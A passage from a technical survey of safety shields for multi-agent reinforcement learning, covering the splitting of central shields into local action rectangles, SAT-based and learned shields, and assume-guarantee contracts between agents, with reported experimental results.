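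*R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₙ,

which is an action rectangle. With two agents, it is a rectangular block in a table that has one agent's actions as rows and the other's as columns, once the allowed rows and columns are next to each other. The local shields are safe only if the central shield allows every joint action in the rectangle.

The joint actions that a central shield allows often don't form a rectangle. Adalat and colleagues give an example much like the two-bit one: two agents each pick 0 or 1, and only (1,1) is unsafe. The three safe joint actions form an L shape, so any set of local shields has to give up at least one of them:

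| Rule | Agent 1 may pick | Agent 2 may pick | Joint actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | depends on agent 2 | depends on agent 1 | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) |
| Allow only what is safe against any choice by the other agent | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Largest rectangle, agent 1 free | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Largest rectangle, agent 2 free | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) |

There are two largest rectangles, and they are equally safe. Two correct central shields can be merged, but merging these rectangles would let both agents pick 1, which is unsafe. So there is no unique most permissive set of local shields. The choice of rectangle can still affect the reward. If (1,0) gives the team the highest reward, only the rectangle that leaves agent 1 free allows it. That rectangle works like a promise that agent 2 will always pick 0, and contracts between agents generalize this idea.

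The loss can be much larger when agents have more actions. Suppose two robots each choose one of five cells and must not choose the same one. A central shield allows 20 of the 25 joint actions. In a rectangle, the robots' sets can't share a cell, so the best split gives two cells to one robot and three to the other. There are 20 such splits, and each keeps only 6 joint actions.

### Growing a rectangle around one safe joint action

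In 2022, Melcer and colleagues published an algorithm that cuts any central shield into local ones. It assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions, which the paper calls a label. For each state of the central shield and each label that can occur there, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks any joint action that the central shield allows. Each agent's set starts with that agent's part of it.
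2. It takes another action of one agent and lists all the joint actions that adding it would make possible, given the other agents' current sets.
3. It adds the action if the central shield allows all of these joint actions and the agents could still work out the shield's next state. Otherwise it rejects the action.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every remaining action of every agent.

If the algorithm starts from (0,0) in the two-agent example and tries agent 1 first, it adds 1 to agent 1's set because (1,0) is safe. It then rejects 1 for agent 2, because (1,1) would become possible. Trying agent 2 first gives the other rectangle. Melcer and colleagues compare this to giving one agent the "right of way".

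One pass is enough because the other agents' sets only grow, so a rejected action can't become acceptable later. No action can be added to the finished rectangle, but a larger rectangle may exist. In the five-cell example, suppose the algorithm starts with robot 1 choosing cell 1 and robot 2 choosing cell 2. If it tries robot 1's actions first, robot 1 gets cells 1, 3, 4 and 5, and robot 2 keeps only cell 2. This allows four joint actions, although a different rectangle allows six.

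The algorithm must check the next state because a central shield may move to different states depending on what each agent did. Suppose several agents each control a valve and observe the flow through all the valves, but not whether the other valves are open. A valve with no flow may be closed, or it may be open and have no flow by chance. If the shield's next state depends on whether the valve is open, the agents can't tell which actions they may take next. The algorithm therefore accepts an action only if each label that could come next identifies a single shield state.

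Melcer and colleagues illustrate both checks with two agents that can stay, move left or move right:

| Candidate | New joint actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (stay, stay) | accepted |
| Agent 1 moves left | (left, stay) | accepted |
| Agent 1 moves right | (right, stay) | rejected, could lead to an unsafe state |
| Agent 2 moves left | (stay, left), (left, left) | rejected, next shield state unclear |
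| Agent 2 moves right | (stay, right), (left, right) | accepted |

Agent 1 may now stay or move left, and agent 2 may stay or move right. The algorithm never has to check (right, right), because agent 1 can't move right.

The paper proves that the resulting local shields enforce everything the central shield enforces and never leave an agent without an action. At worst, they allow a single joint action in each state. A local shield may be impossible to build from one agent's own model, but this method always succeeds if a central shield exists. The split loses no allowed joint actions if, in every state, the central shield allows all combinations of the agents' individually allowed actions and the next state is always unambiguous.

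The proof assumes that the environment accepts every joint action in every state. Suppose it accepts only (0,1) in one state and only (1,0) in another, and that both states have the same label. A central shield can allow both joint actions and let the agents take whichever is available. Local shields that allow both joint actions would also allow (0,0) and (1,1), which the environment never accepts.

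### The central game still has to be solved

Cutting the shield removes communication at run time but doesn't reduce synthesis time, because the central shield must be built first. The method therefore can't handle a team that is too large for a central shield. Melcer and colleagues built two central shields, each for only two agents. Before they removed duplicate and unreachable states, one had 71,130 states and the other 170,348. Synthesis took 273 and 326 seconds in total, nearly all of it spent on the central shields.

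Cutting the central shield also takes time proportional to the number of its states and to the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Making the model smaller helps more than cutting the shield faster. Melcer and colleagues modelled only the agents' relative positions on their grid maps and left out the walls, so a single shield worked on all four maps. Such models are easy to get wrong, however. The first few versions of this one contained "subtle but serious bugs", and any error in the central shield carries over to the local shields.

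### Returns and collisions

On the grid maps, two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per state, and the local shields allowed 22.07. Most of the lost actions were in states where the agents were close together.

In a second task, two particles with momentum had to pass each other without colliding or drifting more than 10 units apart in either direction. The central shield allowed 21.67 joint actions on average, and the local shields allowed 20.81. In one version the agents observed only their relative position, but the shields could still infer the velocity from how the position changed.

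These are the average returns with random starting positions. The last column gives safety violations per 100 test episodes. Agents with either kind of shield had no violations.

| Task | Central shield | Local shields | No shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR map | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| MIT map | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon map | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
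| SUNY map | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
| Momentum, position only | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |
| Momentum, position and velocity | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 2.8 |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield is consistently better. That is fair overall, but some differences are too large to be noise. The local shields did 8 and 5 points worse on the Pentagon and SUNY maps, more than twice the standard error, and almost 10 points better in the momentum task with position only.

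Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that local shields could help despite being stricter, because a central shield may confuse agents that learn separately. A central shield may allow an action at one moment and forbid it at another because of something the agent can't observe, whereas a local shield is consistent. But the advantage may not be robust. When they repeated the position-only test with discounted rewards and no random exploration during evaluation, the central shield scored 29.7 and the 2022 local shields 26.0, a difference within the margin of error.

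The agents also came to rely on their shields. In the position-only task, agents trained with local shields had 235 violations per 100 episodes when they ran without them, compared with 116 for agents that had never had a shield.

### Agents with different observations

The 2022 algorithm doesn't work if one agent can observe something that another can't. Melcer and colleagues extend the approach to such cases. For each state, they choose one rectangle that the central shield allows. An agent may then take an action only if the agent's side of the rectangle contains that action in every state consistent with what the agent observed.

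The choice of rectangles can determine whether any actions remain. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1. In state *s*₀ they must pick the same number, and in *s*₁ they must pick different ones. Agent 1 can tell the states apart, but agent 2 can't. Every rectangle here consists of a single joint action:

| Rectangle in *s*₀ | Rectangle in *s*₁ | Agent 2's action in *s*₀ and *s*₁ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
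| (0,0) | (0,1) | 0 and 1 | no action left |
| (0,0) | (1,0) | 0 and 0 | agent 2 picks 0 |
| (1,1) | (0,1) | 1 and 1 | agent 2 picks 1 |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | 1 and 0 | no action left |

A simple version of the method arbitrarily picks a rectangle for each state and fails if some agent has no action left. Trying every combination is impractical because 100 states with two rectangles each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

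### Choosing rectangles with a SAT solver

Melcer and colleagues therefore turn the choice into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. SAT is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers can handle very large formulas.

The method first lists every safe rectangle that would become unsafe if any action were added. It starts with the rectangle of all joint actions. Whenever a rectangle contains an unsafe joint action, the method replaces it with one copy per agent, each without that agent's part of the unsafe action. In the earlier example, where (1,1) is unsafe, this gives the two largest rectangles. The method then discards any rectangle that lies inside another.

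The formula uses two kinds of variables. The variable *x*(*q*, *d*) means that state *q* uses rectangle *d*, and *y*(*i*, *o*, *a*) means that agent *i* may take action *a* after observation *o*. The formula requires that:

- for every state *q*, *x*(*q*, *d*) is true for some rectangle *d*;
- if *x*(*q*, *d*) is true, then *y*(*i*, *o*, *a*) is false for every observation *o* that agent *i* could make in *q* and every action *a* outside agent *i*'s side of *d*;
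- for every agent *i* and observation *o*, *y*(*i*, *o*, *a*) is true for some action *a*.

In the example with *s*₀ and *s*₁, choosing (0,0) and (0,1) forbids both of agent 2's actions, which breaks the last requirement. The solver would have to choose one of the two combinations that work.

If an agent's current observation isn't enough, the designer can let the shield also use the last few observations. Two successive positions, for example, give a velocity. But no fixed number of observations is always enough. Because the general problem is undecidable and the method always stops, it must sometimes report failure even though local shields exist. It can also fail because it requires a rectangle for states that the agents would never reach under suitable local shields.

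The hardest test had two agents in a dark room. They had to move at every step and could observe only adjacent cells. Each had a flashlight that revealed the other agent up to five cells away for one step and then had to recharge. The 2022 algorithm and the arbitrary choice of rectangles both failed, but the SAT method found local shields. These are the average discounted returns on a 6 × 6 grid with random starting positions:

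| Recharge time | Current observation only | One earlier observation | Two earlier observations | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 4 steps | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| 5 steps | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 |

The unshielded agents had between five and seven violations per 100 episodes, and the shielded agents had none. Ensuring safety without communication reduced performance substantially, especially when the flashlight took a long time to recharge. Memory recovered much of this loss because an agent that has just located the other can move safely for a short time after the light goes out.

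Memory also makes the SAT problem much larger. For this grid, the formula had about 15,000 variables with no earlier observations, 603,000 with one and 25.8 million with two. Cutting the shield took under 0.1 seconds, 3 seconds and 273 seconds, respectively. Melcer and colleagues note that central synthesis still often takes far longer than the cut.

### Local shields that follow a plan

A shield can also track everything that an agent's past observations imply, as in a method Yang and Yoshida published in April 2026. The designer writes a "shield process", which lists the sets of states that the system may enter next and can include conditions and repetition. It may be as simple as "always move to a safe state" or as detailed as a step-by-step plan.

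The method first builds a global machine from this process. The machine tracks the possible states of the system and the current point in the process. At each step, it finds the set of joint actions that lead from all of these possible states to permitted ones, then keeps the largest rectangle within that set. Each agent's local machine tracks every state of the global machine that is consistent with what the agent has observed. It allows an action only if the action is on the agent's side of the rectangle in every one of those states.

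In one example, two agents must each reach a target on a small grid without observing anything. Their observations never change, so a shield that used only the current observation would have to allow the same actions at every step. Yang and Yoshida instead write a three-step plan, which the local machines follow by counting steps. The model checker PRISM confirmed that the agents can't collide or run out of allowed actions.

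The wording of the process has a large effect. Yang and Yoshida compared a cautious version, which applies one rule to all safe states, with a permissive version, which has a separate branch for each combination of observations. The agents chose randomly among their allowed actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles:

| Agents | Cells visible in each direction | Shield | Collision | No allowed action | All reached their targets |
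|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 1 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1 | permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | any | none | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2 | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield never ran out of actions to allow, but it mostly kept the agents where they were. On a 3 × 3 grid, agents trained under it did only slightly better than agents that moved at random under it. With the permissive shield, trained agents reached their targets more often than unshielded ones and never collided.

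The permissive shield can run out of actions partly because the method picks the largest rectangle for each state of the global machine separately, without checking whether these choices leave an action for an agent that can't tell the states apart. Yang and Yoshida suggest using a SAT solver to make the choices together as future work.

### Learning the shields instead

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid central synthesis altogether. Their agents start without a model or a safety specification and learn which actions are safe from the violations they cause. For each agent *i*, a neural network gives every action a score *F*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows actions that score above 0.5. Another network, *D*, scores joint actions. Training adjusts both so that

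*F*(*s*, *a*) = max( *D*(*s*, *a*), minᵢ *F*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ) )

is close to 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones.

This formula makes the local permissions form a safe rectangle. If (1,1) is unsafe, *F* must be low there, so at least one agent's score for picking 1 must be low too. If it is agent 2's, then agent 2 may not pick 1, even though (0,1) is safe. The network *D* gives (0,1) a high score, so *F* is still correct. Each agent's scores are scaled so that its best action always gets a score of 1, so every agent always has at least one allowed action.

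In a grid task and two kitchens from the game *Overcooked*, unsafe actions fell to zero by the end of training. On the grid, unshielded agents at first learned to collide on purpose, because a collision ended the episode and so stopped the small penalty for each step. The learned shield soon blocked these collisions. In the kitchens, shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones, while agents given a large penalty for collisions failed to learn the task.

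However, a learned shield doesn't guarantee safety, and the agents have to cause violations before it can learn to prevent them. The method also requires that every agent observe the full state and that every state have at least one safe joint action, so it doesn't yet work when, for example, a car is already going too fast to stop.

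## Assume-guarantee contracts between agents' shields

If two agents each pick 0 or 1 and only (1,1) is unsafe, agent 1 can pick freely as long as agent 2's shield guarantees that agent 2 always picks 0. A contract records this kind of dependence by stating what an agent's shield guarantees and what it assumes the other agents' shields guarantee. The designer uses the assumptions during synthesis, so the agents don't have to exchange them while they run.

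Computer scientists developed assume-guarantee reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s to verify concurrent programs one component at a time. They write ⟨*A*⟩ *C* ⟨*G*⟩ to mean that component *C* guarantees *G* if *A* holds. In verification the components already exist, but a shield designer has to build them and often has to find the guarantees too.

### How circular assumptions fail

Suppose two robots must both stay out of a crossing that is closed for repairs. Each has the contract "if the other robot stays out, this one stays out". Each robot's guarantee is exactly what the other assumes, so the contracts seem to fit together. But they allow both robots to enter:

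| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 1's contract | Robot 2's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| out | out | kept | kept |
| in | out | broken | kept |
| out | in | kept | broken |
| in | in | kept | kept |

In the last row both assumptions are false, so neither robot breaks its contract. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a network of nine traffic lights. If each light only has to prevent congestion as long as its neighbours do, all nine intersections can be congested from the start without any light failing its task.

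One remedy is to order the agents so that each relies only on those before it. Another is to use the order of time, requiring each robot to stay out at the next step if the other has stayed out up to now. If both start outside, both are outside after one step, therefore also after two, and so on. This induction works only if both start outside and the assumption covers only earlier steps, because otherwise both robots could again enter at the same moment.

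*Assume-Guarantee Distributed Synthesis* (Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) defines a contract under which a system may break its guarantee only if the other system broke the assumption at an earlier step. If each guarantee implies the other system's assumption, neither system can be the first to break its guarantee, so both guarantees hold forever.

The argument works for safety properties because every violation has a first step. It fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen, because no single step violates them. Suppose two robots block each other, and each guarantees to move eventually if the other eventually moves. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

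### Ordering the agents

Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in a fixed order. Agent *i* may rely only on the guarantees of agents 1 to *i* − 1, so agent 1 relies on none.

The main example is a platoon of cars, with car 1 at the back. The environment drives the front car, and a shielded agent drives each of the others. Once a second, each agent brakes, coasts or accelerates, knowing only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. If two cars touch, both stop and no longer respond to their agents.

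The obvious local rule requires each agent to keep its own gap within the limits. Car 1 has a local shield for this rule, but a middle car does not, because the car behind could hit it. Letting the middle car observe the gap behind it wouldn't help, because it still couldn't make the other car brake.

The solution starts with car 1, at the back of the platoon, whose shield guarantees that it never hits car 2. The model for car 2 can therefore leave out crashes from behind, which makes a local shield possible. That shield guarantees that car 2 never hits car 3, and so on up the platoon.

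In general, let φᵢ be the local property of agent *i*. The designer does the following for each agent in turn:

1. Take the model of the whole system and remove every joint action that the most permissive shield for φ₁ ∩ … ∩ φᵢ₋₁ would forbid.
2. Project the remaining model onto agent *i*'s observations.
3. Synthesize a local shield that keeps this projected system inside the restricted projection of φᵢ, which counts an observation as safe only if every matching global state is safe.

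The paper's Theorem 2 states that if all these local shields exist and can be combined, the combination keeps the whole system safe. The proof goes through the agents in order. For agent 1, nothing is removed, so the projection theorem applies directly. Suppose the shields of agents 1 to *i* − 1 together enforce φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁. They then allow only what the most permissive shield for these properties allows, so every move in the real system is also in the model from step 1. Agent *i*'s shield works for every run of that model, including those that remain in the real system.

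Step 1 refers to a central shield, but the designer doesn't have to compute it. A model with extra moves is also sound, because the extra moves only make the shield stricter. For the platoon, it is enough to leave out crashes from behind.

Synthesizing local shields is much faster than synthesizing a central one. For three cars and the full 200-metre range, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the central synthesis after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. A local shield for the full range took 6.5 seconds. Because every agent has the same kind of observations and the same rule, copies of this shield can protect all nine controlled cars in a ten-car platoon.

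The second example is a chemical plant with ten connected production units, each with a storage tank. Each agent controls the inflows to its own unit but can't stop other units from drawing on its tank. No tank may reach 50 litres, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. Unit 9 can't ensure this alone because its outside supplier can't always keep up with demand, so it also needs the units that feed it to have something in their tanks.

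Brorholt and colleagues therefore require all ten units to stay above zero, although the global rule requires this for only two. Units 1 to 3 can buy enough from outside, so they assume nothing about other units. Units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and later units rely on earlier ones in the same way. Only two different shields are needed, one for units with a single outgoing flow and one for units with two. Computing both took less than a second, while computing a central shield was infeasible.

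In both examples the designers wrote the guarantees by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call finding suitable local properties "an art", though the platoon needed no guarantees beyond the global rule.

### Training the agents one after another

The guarantees can also simplify learning. Agents that learn at the same time change each other's environment, so what an agent learned earlier may no longer apply. Brorholt and colleagues propose cascading learning, which trains agents one at a time and freezes each agent's policy after training.

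The method first builds a dependency graph. Agent *i* depends on agent *j* if *j*'s choices can change how likely *i* is to make certain observations. The graph must have no cycles. The method starts by training an agent that depends on no other, then moves on to agents that depend only on those already trained. While an agent trains, all later agents act at random, which does not affect it.

In the platoon, a car depends on the car ahead, whose speed it observes. It would also depend on the car behind if that car could hit it, but the shields prevent this. Training can therefore run from front to back. Similarly, the plant's agents train from unit 10 down to unit 1, because no upstream tank can run dry. In both cases, the training order is the reverse of the order in which the shields rely on each other.

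Each agent thus trains on the same distribution of observations it will meet in the finished system. If every agent also finds its best policy, and that policy is unique, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can lower one agent's cost without raising another's. The first agent's cost depends only on its own policy, so any change to that policy raises its cost. With that policy fixed, the same holds for the next agent, and so on. The total cost may still be higher than necessary, because each agent minimizes only its own cost.

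The experiments compared cascading learning with a single learner that controls all the agents, and with MAPPO, a widely used method for training several agents together. MAPPO had no shield and instead received a penalty for every step in an unsafe state. These are the lowest costs reported:

| Method | Shield | Platoon of ten cars | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | yes | 71,871 (average) | not stated |
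| One learner for all agents | yes | slightly below random | 292 |
| Cascading learning | yes | 26,435 | 172 |
| MAPPO, best policy | no | 16,854 | 291 |

The platoon's cost is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. With nine controlled cars, a cost of 26,435 corresponds to an average gap of about 29 metres, and MAPPO's best result to about 19. Brorholt and colleagues inspected MAPPO's policy and found that it kept the cars very close together at the risk of a crash. Most MAPPO runs did far worse, and penalties often raised their cost above 100,000. The shielded agents had no violations.

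The ten-metre difference is therefore partly due to the safety requirement. It doesn't isolate that effect, because the shielded agents also used a different learning algorithm, and cascading learning loses some coordination.

### Certifying all the guarantees together

An order doesn't always exist. If the platoon drove around a ring road, with the front car following the last one, every car would need a guarantee from the car behind, so no car could come first in the order.

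Adalat and colleagues handle such cases by checking all the guarantees at once. Each agent has a local obligation, which is a safety formula about matters that concern that agent. A contract is a tuple ⟨φ₁, …, φₙ⟩ with one obligation per agent, and each agent may assume that all the others meet theirs. To certify a contract, the method does the following:

1. It checks that the obligations together imply the global rule.
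2. It turns each obligation into a safety automaton and builds the contract product. A state of this product is (*s*, *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ), where *s* is the joint state of the environment and *q*ᵢ is the state of agent *i*'s automaton.
3. It starts with the set *W* of all product states. It removes every state in which some automaton is in its bad state, and every state without an action rectangle whose joint actions all lead back into *W*. It repeats this until nothing changes.
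4. If the initial state is still in *W*, it certifies the contract and picks one such rectangle for each remaining state. Agent *i*'s shield allows agent *i*'s side of the rectangle.

The final *W* is called the greatest fixed point because it is the largest set that step 3 leaves unchanged. When a state has several suitable rectangles, the method chooses the one with the most individual actions and breaks ties by choosing the one with the most joint actions. For the two robots that must choose different cells out of five, it therefore chooses a split of two and three cells over a split of one and four.

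Soundness follows by the usual induction over time. The system starts in *W*, and every joint action in a certified rectangle keeps it there, so no agent ever breaks its obligation. Because *W* protects all the obligations together, no agent relies on an unproved guarantee.

In the pressure-plate test, each holder must not leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, and the runner must always have a way back. These obligations let the runner cross, which its stricter local rule had prevented.

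That contract isn't really circular, because the holders can stay on their plates without help. An ordered method could probably certify the holders first and the runner last.

### Certification needs the full joint state

The agents' shields are separate but computed jointly. A rectangle may consist of a single joint action, so a state survives step 3 whenever at least one joint action is safe there. The final *W* is therefore exactly the winning region of a central game for the same obligations. The contract changes what this game must enforce and how the agents share the permissions, but it does not make the game smaller and even adds one automaton per agent.

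The platoon example shows how the two methods differ in scale. In Brorholt and colleagues' version, if speeds change in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, one car's local model has about 51,000 states, while the joint model for ten cars has about 5 × 10³². Adalat and colleagues use a platoon of three cars with speeds of at most 2 m/s and gaps below 20 metres. Their other environments are also small, with two or three agents on grids such as 5 × 5 or 7 × 4.

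Execution without communication also depends on a condition that Adalat and colleagues call local mask identifiability, which requires that each agent can work out its own allowed actions from its observation history and the name of the current contract. It doesn't need to know the other agents' allowed actions. But if two situations look the same to an agent and the certified rectangles allow it different actions in each, it can't tell which shield entry applies. In training, Adalat and colleagues give each agent enough extra information to avoid this. A designer must check whether real agents can observe that information or would need it sent to them.

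### Searching for contracts and choosing among them

Adalat and colleagues automate part of the designer's work with a program that lists candidate contracts, tests each one and keeps those it can certify. The designer supplies the elementary statements, for example "this train yields to that train" or "this car follows conservatively". The program combines them into short formulas, such as "always *p*", with at most two per agent. It therefore can't find a useful promise that requires a statement the designer didn't supply.

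These are the results of the search:

| Environment | Global rule | Contracts considered | Certified | Kept with obligations stricter than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | keep every gap within limits | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector (routing on a grid) | keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland (trains) | no deadlocked trains | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Foraging | no failed attempts to load food | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
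| Pressure plates | the runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Warehouse | don't block a robot carrying a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

The certified share ranges from 0.2% for the platoon to 50% for the pressure plates, where the program considered only two candidates. In the warehouse, no stricter contract passed certification, so the gain there must have come from certifying the robots' existing duties together.

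Several certified contracts may be equally safe but lead to different rewards. A contract that allows fewer actions can be better because it can make it easier for agents to learn to coordinate. Adalat and colleagues therefore use a bandit algorithm to choose between contracts during training, which balances trying little-used contracts against reusing successful ones.

The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes. The algorithm then multiplies all earlier counts and scores by 0.95, adds the new result, and chooses the contract *C* with the highest value of

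μ(*C*) + β √( log(1 + max(1, *N*)) / *N*(*C*) ).

Here μ(*C*) is the discounted average reward under *C*, *N*(*C*) is the discounted number of blocks that used *C*, and *N* is the total of these counts over all contracts. The square root term gives a bonus to contracts that the agents have rarely used lately. Old results are discounted because they become misleading as the agents improve. A result from 14 blocks ago counts about half as much as a new one. For foraging, Adalat and colleagues set β to 0 because some contracts were safe but yielded little reward.

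The agents change contracts only between episodes, and each new episode must start in a state that the new contract's certificate covers. Every episode is therefore safe, whichever contract the bandit chooses. Between episodes, the agents must agree on the current contract and may exchange their scores.

A further theorem gives a condition under which certified contracts still allow the best safe behaviour. Suppose an optimal safe policy picks one joint action in each state. If some certified contract allows that action in every state the policy can reach, the best policy under the certified contracts is as good as the best safe policy overall. In principle, a contract could meet this condition by allowing only the optimal action in each state, but writing it would require already knowing the optimum. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the bandit or the learning agents will find the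 optimum.

The experiments covered these six environments and 15 algorithm variants: eight without shields, five with ordinary shields and two with contracts. Each ran three times for a million steps. Where ordinary local shields existed, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with ordinary ones and came close to the result of a shielded central controller.

The ordinary local shields were a weak baseline, however, because they had to be safe against every possible move by a teammate. None of the variants used Melcer and colleagues' method of cutting a central shield into rectangles, which needs much the same central computation. The results therefore show that coordinating in advance helps, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the contracts. Choosing contracts added no noticeable training time, although the reported times exclude building the library.

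### Deriving contracts from failed synthesis

Researchers in reactive synthesis studied how to build cooperating programs long before anyone applied contracts to shields. According to *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems* (2021), most of their assume-guarantee algorithms either need the user to supply assumptions or require a joint strategy before synthesis starts.

Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, use each program's own specification as the assumption. Their example has two programs that share a resource. Only one may use it at a time, and a program that requests it must eventually get it. The result depends on what each program may assume:

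| Assumption about the other program | Result |
|---|---|
| It cooperates fully | A solution exists, but one program may wait forever if the other stops making requests |
| It may do anything | No solution |
| It won't violate its own specification | Peterson's protocol, a well-known solution |

In Peterson's protocol, a program that wants the resource raises a flag and gives the other program priority. It then waits only while the other program has its flag up and still has priority.

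Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the two specifications. Chatterjee and Henzinger require that program 1 satisfy "Φ₂ implies Φ₁" whatever program 2 does, and that program 2 satisfy "Φ₁ implies Φ₂" whatever program 1 does. They also require that the two programs together satisfy both Φ₁ and Φ₂. The last condition rules out cases like the two robots in the closed crossing, where both implications hold only because both specifications fail. The algorithm finds such programs by solving a game over the whole system. For safety rules, Chatterjee and Henzinger show that a designer can instead solve two simplified versions of this game, each keeping the details that matter to one program.

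The other program's specification is sometimes too weak an assumption. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of two systems that must each send one packet over a shared bus before a deadline. If both send at once, the bus rejects both packets. Assuming that the other system will eventually succeed doesn't determine when the bus will be free, so the two systems could keep colliding or both keep waiting.

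Their algorithm, called negotiation, derives the missing assumptions:

1. Start without any assumptions or guarantees.
2. Check whether each system can meet its specification and its current guarantee under its current assumption. If both can, stop and return the contracts.
3. If one system would fail even with the other's full cooperation, stop and report failure.
4. Otherwise, work out a restriction on the other system that would let this one succeed. Add it to this system's assumption and to the other system's guarantee, then return to step 2.

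On the bus, system 0 first requires that system 1 not send after the second cycle. System 1 then requires that system 0 not send in the second cycle. System 1 can now send in the second cycle and system 0 in a later one, so the negotiation ends after two rounds.

Each system works with its own state and the other's visible outputs, so the algorithm never builds the joint state space. This can reduce the computation needed for synthesis and produce controllers that use only local information. But because the general problem is undecidable, the algorithm may miss a solution or never stop.

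One obstacle is that there may be no single least restrictive assumption, just as there may be no single best action rectangle. Suppose a system must guess the environment's next move, heads or tails, and fails if it guesses wrong. It can succeed if it assumes the environment will play one particular sequence, but allowing even one more sequence would make some guess uncertain. Each of the infinitely many sequences gives a different assumption, and none is less restrictive than the others. Majumdar and colleagues keep only what all the least restrictive assumptions have in common, which here is nothing, so their algorithm finds no contract.

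The same research group has since applied contracts to supervisory control. MPI-SWS's *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Distributed Supervisory Control* lists a 2026 paper by Mainhardt and Schmuck on negotiating contracts between decentralized supervisors.

### Promises about what must eventually happen

Safety contracts can't stop two agents from waiting for each other forever. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) develops contracts that can. In its example, two factory robots must both keep returning to the same cell for materials. If one stays there, the other can never load, so each needs the other to guarantee that it will always eventually leave.

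To avoid circular reasoning, they make the guarantees unconditional. If *A*ᵢ is the assumption of robot *i*, *G*ᵢ its guarantee and Φᵢ its task, then robot *i* must satisfy

*G*ᵢ ∧ (*A*ᵢ → Φᵢ).

Each robot must keep its guarantee even if the other robot breaks its own, so both guarantees hold. Each guarantee implies the other robot's assumption, so both assumptions hold and both robots complete their tasks. This proof doesn't need induction over time, so it also works for guarantees without a deadline.

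The algorithm represents assumptions and strategies as templates, which are lists of conditions on moves. A condition can forbid a robot from making a certain move, allow the move only finitely often, or require it infinitely often if the robot keeps having the chance. A template allows many strategies, much as a shield allows many actions. If the two robots' templates conflict, the algorithm adds the conflict to both tasks and computes new templates.

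This negotiation always ends, and it finds a contract whenever the two robots could succeed by cooperating. Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm can't guarantee this. The guarantee is possible here because there are only two players, they take turns, and both can base their moves on the state of the whole game. The robots don't have to reveal their tasks to a central planner, but each computation still covers the joint positions of both. The method gives a designer automatic contracts and protects against endless waiting, but it doesn't shrink the model or let the robots act on local observations alone.

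### Learning under a contract without a model

All these methods need a model of the environment. Kazemi and colleagues replace the model with reinforcement learning, although someone still has to write the contracts. Each component's task is given as an automaton. Its controller uses its own full state but only the automaton state of each neighbour, which it observes or receives. Sending the state of a four-state automaton takes two bits per step, however complicated the neighbour is.

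Each controller learns in a game against an opponent that chooses the neighbours' behaviour, picking whatever is worst for the controller within the neighbours' contracts. The minimax-Q algorithm searches for the policy that does best against this opponent. Components of the same type can share one policy, so the designer may need to train only one controller for many similar intersections or rooms. Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on a grid with several agents, room temperature control in a building, and traffic light control.

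Combining the local results gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole system completes its tasks. The bound is cautious because it is computed against a worst-case opponent. Unlike a shield, the learned controllers may fail, both during and after learning.

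## Combining probabilistic shields and dividing a risk budget

Safety games do not account for probabilities, so if a gust strong enough to blow the drone into the wall can occur in every cell, however rarely, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the risk of a later violation stays below a threshold.

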